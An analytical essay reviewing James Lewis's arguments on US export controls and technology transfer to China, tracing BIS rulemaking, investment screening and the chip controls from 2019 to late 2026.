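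Lewis did not want BIS to wait for all the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree. He thought five or six countries might be enough for artificial intelligence or quantum computing, and cited as a precedent an agreement between the United States and Japan on exports of high-performance computers. Hanke's testimony supports him on speed, since a new control can take two to three years to get through Wassenaar, which had 42 members. There is also some evidence that countries will cooperate outside Wassenaar, as many allies created or strengthened their own investment screening after FIRRMA, and the Treasury Department advised several of them.

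Lewis also told BIS not to use "economic security" to justify controls. He wrote that the United States had restricted technology to deny military advantages, slow the spread of weapons and keep regions stable, but not to protect its companies' commercial lead. Others in Washington gave more weight to economic strength. In *Defining "Emerging Technologies"*, Lichtenbaum, Ban and Johnson describe a November 2018 talk in which Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, argued that reviving manufacturing would strengthen both the economy and the defense industry. They suggest that this thinking might be driving the new controls.

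This principle is hard to reconcile with Lewis's argument in the same comments that the United States should use access to its technology as leverage against China's mercantilist policies. A government that withholds technology until China cuts its subsidies is restricting exports for an economic purpose. Lewis could answer that breaking down trade barriers is different from protecting an American firm's market share, but a company denied a license or an ally asked to deny licenses too would see little difference.

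### Robots, graphics chips and students

Lewis wanted controls to cover intellectual property, know-how and production equipment, but generally not finished commercial goods. His first example was Kuka, a German robotics firm that a Chinese company had bought. Lewis wrote that the Germans regretted allowing the sale because it gave China technologies and markets it had been unable to reach. The rules he drew from the case suggest that Germany should have blocked the sale, though he did not say so outright. He proposed requiring approval for any joint venture between a Chinese company and a firm developing emerging technology, and for any transfer of the technology itself. He thought legitimate buyers should generally be able to buy robots for ordinary factories. If the buyers copied them, he wanted the United States to respond with patent suits, penalties, sanctions and trade measures.

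The distinction follows from what Lewis had said about stolen designs. Someone who buys a robot maker gets its engineers, production methods and customers, whereas someone who buys only a robot still has to work out how to make another to the same standard.

His second example was the sale of graphics processing units (GPUs) to Chinese companies developing smart cars, which some people wanted to stop. Lewis thought selling the chips to commercial users posed no unacceptable risk, and compared the dispute to old worries about exporting the Xbox game console, which contained an advanced chip. He believed China could succeed at reverse engineering in only a few emerging fields, including biotechnology, materials, surveillance and some uses of artificial intelligence.

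The robot argument applies less well to GPUs. Lewis was probably right that a carmaker could not learn to manufacture an advanced chip by taking one apart. But a buyer can benefit from a processor without copying it, and the same processor can serve a car company or an army. Brown and Singh had similarly noted that image recognition software built for social networks and online shopping could also track terrorists. For general-purpose chips, Lewis's position therefore depends on being able to tell who the user is. He still held it in a later essay, *The End of Export Controls*, which said the best policy was "to export chips to China, but not their production technology". By then, Washington had restricted both.

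Start-ups needed separate treatment because they often cannot protect their intellectual property and do not know the rules. Lewis recommended counterintelligence, CFIUS oversight of Chinese investment, and a campaign to teach founders and venture capitalists their obligations.

Lewis weighed gains and losses in the same way for Chinese students and engineers in the United States. They learn valuable skills there, and Beijing works hard to bring them home through programs such as Thousand Talents, often successfully. Lewis asked whether Americans would "rather have them here working for us or there working for them". He concluded that the United States gained more than it lost and that export controls were the wrong way to limit the losses. He preferred internal company safeguards and more counterespionage.

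Brown and Singh reported that Chinese nationals made up a quarter of STEM graduate students in the United States, and they listed universities among the channels of technology transfer. Lewis did not estimate how many of these students went home or what they took with them. He based his broader argument that working with Chinese civilian firms was worth the leakage on interviews in which companies told him they gained much more than they lost. Companies are good judges of their own profits, but if a technology ends up in a weapon, most of the harm falls on others.

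### The report and the debate of autumn 2019

Lewis returned to the subject on September 4, 2019, with *Emerging Technologies and Managing the Risk of Tech Transfer to China*. He wrote that China's government and some of its companies would use any means, legal or illegal, to acquire technology, and that new restrictions were necessary. He still judged restrictions by whether they would harm the American economy.

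On October 29 he moderated a discussion of the same question with people who had created or were running the new system. The panelists, listed in CSIS's *Managing the Risk of Tech Transfer to China* (2019), were Hanke, Michael Brown of the Pentagon study, Eileen Albanese of BIS, and Thomas Feddo, the Treasury official who oversaw CFIUS. According to Abarinova's *China's Technology, Economy and Military Are All Advancing at an Alarming Rate* (2019), Brown said that the government could keep technology in good hands if it knew the end use, worked with allies and kept reviewing the product. This is close to Lewis's catch-all. Albanese wanted rules specific enough that companies would know what they had to do. Hanke favored publicly naming and sanctioning those who stole intellectual property.

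Brown also said that Chinese theft cost America $600 billion a year, twice the estimate for stolen intellectual property that he and Singh had cited in January 2018. Lewis, who was moderating, had called most such estimates unreliable two years earlier.

### What BIS did

BIS received well over 200 comments. According to Lichtenbaum and colleagues, lawyers who reviewed them, Microsoft asked for controls tailored to particular uses or users, much as Lewis had. Google wanted an exemption for sharing controlled information with foreign employees inside the United States, because the existing rule made it harder to recruit and keep talent. Amazon objected that artificial intelligence, microprocessors and robotics were already everywhere and therefore not emerging. The Semiconductor Industry Association worried about the United States acting alone.

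Lewis agreed with the companies about openness and narrow rules. But many of them urged BIS not to control products that foreign competitors already sold, and he considered foreign availability one of the Cold War tests that were out of date. He also wanted to require approval for joint ventures, though industry had just defeated a narrower version of that idea in Congress.

By mid-2021 BIS had still not finished defining emerging technologies. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a staff review for the commission that heard Hanke, found a temporary control on software for analyzing satellite and aerial images, and controls on 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons. The 24 items came out of existing international talks and did not seem to match the categories BIS had proposed in 2018. For foundational technologies, BIS had asked for comments in August 2020, received 54, and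 published nothing more. Three months after the review, Hanke reported that Commerce did not intend to issue broad lists and would write narrow controls on specific items, as it always had.

The delay undid much of FIRRMA's work on start-ups. Hanke thought CFIUS had probably not reviewed a single minority investment on the basis of the new emerging and foundational controls. In his worst case, a Chinese state-owned company could take 10 percent of an American quantum computing firm and a board seat, and CFIUS could not review the deal unless export controls already covered that technology. Rafaelof pointed out that CFIUS could still block some deals. In May 2020, it stopped Ekso Bionics, a California maker of robotic suits, from forming a joint venture with Chinese investors. Hanke helped write FIRRMA and has a stake in blaming its implementation, but Rafaelof came to much the same view of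 BIS.

The failure supports Lewis's warning that precise limits would not keep up with new technology. It is less clear that his catch-all would have solved the problem. He relied on CFIUS to watch Chinese investment in start-ups, while CFIUS relied on BIS to identify critical technologies. A control based on the buyer would have let BIS avoid identifying them, and CFIUS would probably not have known which technologies counted as critical. Hanke's proposal to let CFIUS designate technologies for its own reviews deals with this more directly. Hanke argued that investment and exports create different risks, since an investor can learn a company's plans and meet its key staff without receiving any controlled item.

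### Can a list of buyers work?

While the technology lists stalled, Washington increasingly used lists of buyers. The main one is the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a special license to receive some or all American goods and technology. Rafaelof judged it useful against specific bad actors, but thought controls on a technology or its use worked better against broad risks.

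A company on a restricted list can get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that is not listed. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with the 50 percent rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS suspended the rule that November for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until January 10, 2027.

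BIS's notice does not mention China, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce between the two countries. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that Beijing took a matching step and cited the latest round of trade talks. A rule meant to stop evasion has thus become a bargaining chip. Lewis had wanted access to technology to serve as leverage, but one drawback is that the gap stays open while the two countries negotiate.

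Ownership rules also don't cover independent companies that help the military. Rafaelof describes China's policy of military-civil fusion, which is meant to draw civilian innovation into defense and makes commercial and military research harder to tell apart. Lewis's list depends on that distinction. A company could buy goods for genuine commercial use and start supplying the military a year later, so officials would have to keep checking after the export.

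BIS has recently used a broader test for one kind of customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A company can't avoid the rule by creating a new subsidiary, because the test is where the parent is located. But the rule applies equally to a Chinese retailer and a Chinese weapons laboratory, and Lewis's list was supposed to prevent this imprecision.

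### Investment rules in 2026

The FIRRMA system still applies to foreign investment in the United States, and the government now wants to speed it up for investors it knows. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reports that a program to vet frequent filers in advance should begin in 2027.

The larger change concerns American investment in China. In 2021 Hanke had supported screening it, partly because of the joint ventures that FIRRMA left out. President Biden ordered restrictions in August 2023, and they took effect on January 2, 2025. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) explain that the order addressed the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment and help companies succeed. This is similar to Lewis's concern about know-how. The Treasury received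 about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. Congress put the program into law in December 2025.

On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed to extend its outbound investment rules. The current rules forbid investment in Chinese companies whose artificial intelligence systems meet certain tests of use or computing power, and require only notification for some others. The proposal would forbid investment in a Chinese developer of any such system and add much of biotechnology, including medicines (WilmerHale, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules*, 2026). It would also cover hypersonic systems and supercomputing, apply to countries such as Russia and Iran as well as China, and exempt stock purchases and investments of $50,000 or less (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026).

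In 2019, Lewis described artificial intelligence as a field whose network ran from Silicon Valley through Britain, Canada and Israel to China, and warned that constraining it could slow American innovation. A ban on funding every Chinese AI developer is much less targeted than anything he proposed that year. The Treasury is taking comments until December 7, 2026.

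## Why did Lewis come to doubt export controls, and what has happened since?

In 2022 Lewis still wanted more export controls. In CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, which he wrote around October of that year, he called the latest proposals for allied controls "timely" and thought governments could agree on them before January 2025. He wanted the new rules to cover more software and rely less on performance limits for hardware. About a year later he called export controls "a relic."

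That line comes from *Rethinking Technology Transfer Policy toward China*, the white paper in which Lewis also took a tougher position on theft. CSIS probably published it in the second half of 2023, since it mentions Huawei's Chinese-made phone chip and describes the Wassenaar Arrangement as 27 years old. The Japan External Trade Organization, a government body, paid for it. Japan had an interest in the subject because it had joined the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

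### The case against controls

Lewis assumes that China will advance no matter what the West does, because it invests heavily in science and also steals technology. At best, the West can slow it down. Controls were more likely to work during the Cold War because, unlike with China today, the two sides hardly traded and a few rich Western economies did most of the advanced research.

He then argues that controls backfire. A country that can't buy a product finds a substitute or learns to make the product itself, and the American companies that used to sell it lose customers, often permanently. His example is Huawei, which turned to Chinese-made chips for its 5G phones. The chips didn't match foreign ones on performance or price, but they were good enough to get around the controls.

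These two arguments are in tension. If China would have built its own chips anyway, the controls don't deserve much of the blame. Lewis can hold both views if controls add to an effort already underway, but then the size of their effect matters a great deal, and he doesn't estimate it.

His remaining argument is that the military balance depends on the size and capability of forces, doctrine and strategy, and that no single technology, including artificial intelligence, guarantees an advantage. In *The End of Export Controls*, a shorter companion essay, Lewis goes further and says that fears about China using advanced chips for AI rest on a misunderstanding of the technology, but he doesn't say what the misunderstanding is.

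The companion essay makes a large exception for chipmaking equipment. Lewis credits American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on it with setting China back years, so "relic" is much too strong a word for his position. He objects to limits on finished chips, whose sale to commercial users he already supported in 2019.

### Machine tools, satellites and other precedents

Lewis draws on several past cases. In the 1980s, a Japanese firm sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped it build quieter submarines. Washington imposed tight controls on American toolmakers, and Lewis says most of them left the business within a few years because they could not export. Until 1999, American limits on encryption exports let foreign software companies gain ground in the early internet market. In the early 2000s, the Commerce Department tried to restrict China's access to high-performance computer chips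 and talked of keeping China "two generations behind". China still got the computing power it needed, because older chips were often good enough, and it tried harder to make its own. Lewis says restrictions on drone exports led other countries to build their own industries, including the one in Turkey that makes the Bayraktar.

The fifth case is satellites. According to Lewis, China learned to improve its rockets by launching American satellites in the 1980s. The United States then blocked exports of satellites and their components, and put onerous conditions on European manufacturers that used American parts. The Europeans developed their own parts, and American suppliers permanently lost market share. Lewis adds that China "now launches more satellites than the United States". That was wrong in 2023, when SpaceX alone launched far more satellites than China. Lewis notes in a companion essay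 that the European Union sometimes subsidized the new suppliers, so the American rules were not the only reason they succeeded.

Lewis helped rewrite the satellite and encryption rules, so he knows these cases well but also has a stake in showing that the old rules failed. He picked only cases in which controls failed, and he tends to treat whatever followed a control as its result, even when there were other causes. American toolmakers, for example, were already losing business to Japanese competitors.

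Research on the Cold War partly supports Lewis. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, examines CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies controlled sales to Communist countries. It concludes that the system kept expanding, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union still got key technologies. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, argues instead that the controls were critical to the West's success. But Marks also says they worked much better because the Soviet Union and China had chosen to isolate their economies, and China has long since stopped doing that.

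### Restricting what China sells

Lewis proposed to restrict what China sells more than what it buys, arguing that "China as a supplier is more dangerous than China as a customer." Western governments would keep Chinese products out of their markets if the companies had built them with stolen designs, coerced transfers or illicit subsidies. They would also take the practice of buying only from trustworthy suppliers, developed for 5G networks, and apply it to other technologies.

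World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit this kind of discrimination, so Lewis would invoke Article XXI, which lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests. He would have the G7 countries press China jointly, as Western governments did over missile sales in the 1990s, when they raised the subject at every level and every meeting for several years. Lewis conceded that China was weaker then and cared less about missile sales than it now does about acquiring technology.

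It is hard to prove that a product contains stolen technology, because it can combine stolen, licensed and original work. Even a company that believes its technology was stolen may fail to prove it, as Siemens did when it sued United Imaging in China. Lewis would ask intelligence agencies and companies for evidence, but he rejected the standard of proof used in WTO cases as too cumbersome and would judge China on its conduct over decades. That record might justify shutting out an industry, but customs officers couldn't use it to identify which products contain stolen technology. In practice, the policy would restrict Chinese goods in whichever industries Western governments chose.

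Article XXI gives weaker legal protection than Lewis suggests. In December 2022 a WTO panel ruled that the United States could not use it to justify its steel and aluminum tariffs. Washington dismissed the ruling, but allies that care more about the WTO would find that harder to do.

Lewis wanted to restrict exports of China's new airliner, the C919, for example, but so far only Chinese-owned airlines have confirmed orders for it, so a Western ban would hurt China very little. A ban on electric vehicles would hurt China far more, but Lewis didn't include them among the industries he said China had built through subsidies, espionage and theft.

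Lewis expected retaliation, which he called "the cost of confrontation". China has since shown how damaging it can be. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, China passed an export control law in 2020, modeled heavily on the American one, and in 2023 began to require licenses for materials such as gallium and graphite. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that Chinese controls on rare earths, a group of metals, "spooked" Washington into a technology détente. If the United States gave way, smaller allies probably would too. Acting together would spread the losses from retaliation, but each government would still be tempted to leave the others to bear them.

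### What changed after 2019

Lewis's goals changed less than his choice of tools. In 2023 he still ruled out decoupling, called for an "incremental and flexible approach" and wanted unclassified fundamental research free of controls. He supported bans on arms sales to China and controls on technology for weapons of mass destruction, which he thought slowed Iran and North Korea. He also called unfettered transfers to Chinese military users "foolhardy", so he kept the core of his 2019 catch-all control.

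But he now put less faith in withholding technology and more in withholding access to Western markets. He also trusted companies less. In 2019 he had relied on their accounts of what they gained from China, but the 2023 paper advises readers to be skeptical of firms that say they can manage the risk of theft. He had also told BIS in 2019 not to use "economic security" to justify export controls. Four years later he wanted to use a security exception to limit imports, partly because China's trade practices distorted the world economy. He doesn't explain why economic harm should count as a security threat when limiting imports but not when controlling exports.

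### A successor to Wassenaar

In CSIS's *Building A Tech Alliance*, Lewis suggested two ways to form the organization that any joint pressure on China would need. The essay appeared in October 2024 in Girishankar's (2024) collection, *Staying Ahead in the Global Technology Race*. Lewis wrote that Wassenaar had lost its strategic purpose and suffered from Russia's membership. Countries could either start from the G7 and add others such as Australia, South Korea and the Netherlands, he suggested, or keep Wassenaar and remove Russia and perhaps Hungary.

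He thought Europe would be the hardest to persuade. Europeans do not share the goal of preserving American dominance, and when officials in Brussels talk of "tech sovereignty" they mean independence from the United States as well as China. The proposal therefore had to come from the president or a senior cabinet member, preferably together with Japan and a European government, and it had to offer something positive, such as joint work on new technologies. This account of the allies is more realistic than the 2023 paper's, and it makes that paper's plan for a united G7 look less likely to work.

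Lewis suggested launching the alliance in the spring of 2025. That April, the Trump administration imposed very high tariffs on both allies and rivals. Some governments had already begun to act outside Wassenaar. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* reports that individual members adopted their own controls on critical technologies in 2024, and that in September of that year BIS introduced a framework for controls shared among smaller groups of countries. Lewis had told BIS in 2019 that a handful of countries might be enough.

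He has written little on the subject since. CSIS's list of his recent work includes a May 2026 panel on the technology side of the Trump-Xi summit, but no new paper on export controls.

### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, BIS restricted sales to China of high-end chips and the equipment and know-how for making them on October 7, 2022. The officials behind the rules had anticipated part of Lewis's objection. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says they wanted to stop China from making its own advanced chips and chipmaking equipment by cutting off Western components.

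The first version of the controls left a large gap. Gregory Allen reported for CSIS (2025) that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, kept selling China slightly slower models, which BIS judged "nearly comparable" for training AI. BIS extended the controls to many more chips and machines in October 2023. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that in December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly.

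The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to David Feith's June 2026 testimony for the Hudson Institute. It later approved sales of the H20 and of a similar chip from AMD. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes worries among former officials that the government was trading security decisions for trade concessions or revenue. In January 2026 BIS issued a new export policy for the much more capable H200, and Beijing decided to block imports of it, according to CSIS's *America's Technology Long Game*.

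The remote-access rule of November 2026 tightened export controls again. Chinese AI developers had been renting American chips in overseas data centers instead of importing them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, reports that the rule restricted this practice, added license requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

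### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Several studies support Lewis on substitution. CSIS (2024) found that the controls had helped move China toward removing all American technology from its chip industry. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* adds that the controls brought together Chinese companies and institutes that had not been fully committed to reducing their reliance on the United States. In *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), Imran Khalid cites an *American Affairs* analysis concluding that China's chipmaking equipment industry is more mature than seemed plausible a few years ago. Khalid also reports that Huawei is building factories in Shenzhen to make advanced chips.

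But China's drive to make its own chips long predates the October 2022 rules, which probably strengthened a policy that already existed.

Some of China's progress also came from equipment that the controls failed to cover. China has several hundred deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older generation of the equipment that prints circuits onto chips. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate that these machines can produce millions of high-end processor dies in 2026 for Huawei to package into AI accelerators. They want to restrict such machines across all of China and stop foreign firms from servicing those already there. Their findings count against the controls as written but support Lewis's view that restricting production equipment matters most.

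A bigger problem with Lewis's advice to keep selling finished chips is that Beijing can stop Chinese manufacturers from buying them. He wrote that those manufacturers would still prefer American chips, which was probably true, but when Washington moved to allow sales of the H200, the Chinese government blocked them. If China turns down chips it needs so that its own suppliers can grow, selling them more freely won't keep it dependent.

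### How much does China still need American chips?

China remains well behind in AI chips. A speaker at a CFR media briefing said that the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China did not plan to match it for two years. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it wrote the 2022 rules, said in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026) that China was "a couple of generations behind" and credited the equipment controls. That gap is almost exactly the goal that Lewis had mocked from the early 2000s. Chris McGuire, another former official, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia. Both men helped make the policy they are defending, but Chinese AI developers rented American chips abroad while Beijing pushed for self-reliance, which gives the two men's view some support.

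Lewis's comparison with the computer chips of the early 2000s therefore fits AI poorly. An AI developer can use older chips, but it needs more of them and more time.

In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) agrees with Lewis that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead, and wants to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. Rhodium Group tried to quantify the delay by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, under a policy of more trade and a policy of strict enforcement.

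| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trade | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

These scenarios allow only a rough test of Lewis's argument. If he is entirely right, strict controls make Chinese chipmaking grow quickly and trade makes it grow slowly. The American lead in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement still gives the larger lead in 2027. On these figures, controls don't reduce the American lead in computing power, even on his assumptions. Controls could still make American chip companies lose sales that they never recover, which was his other concern, but the table doesn't measure this.

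The value of a temporary lead depends on how AI develops in the meantime. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A few years of delay could matter enormously if the first to develop models that build their own successors would gain a decisive advantage, but Wessner's call for long-term investment looks better if the gains come gradually. In 2023, Lewis treated AI as one military technology among many and didn't consider that self-improvement might give the first developer a decisive advantage.

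In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) blame Washington for the controls' weakness and accuse it of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". They wrote after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group, citing press reports, says the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, 2026.

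Even a determined BIS would find chips hard to police. Barath Harithas, in Girishankar's collection, noted that Nvidia shipped more than a million leading chips in 2023 and that 609 of them could fit in one freight box. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, sold 53 of them that year, and each needed 13 truck-sized containers. Harithas concluded that chip controls mainly raise China's costs in the short run, and that enforcement should focus on the machines. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely waver between trade and strict enforcement, while Beijing keeps working toward self-reliance.
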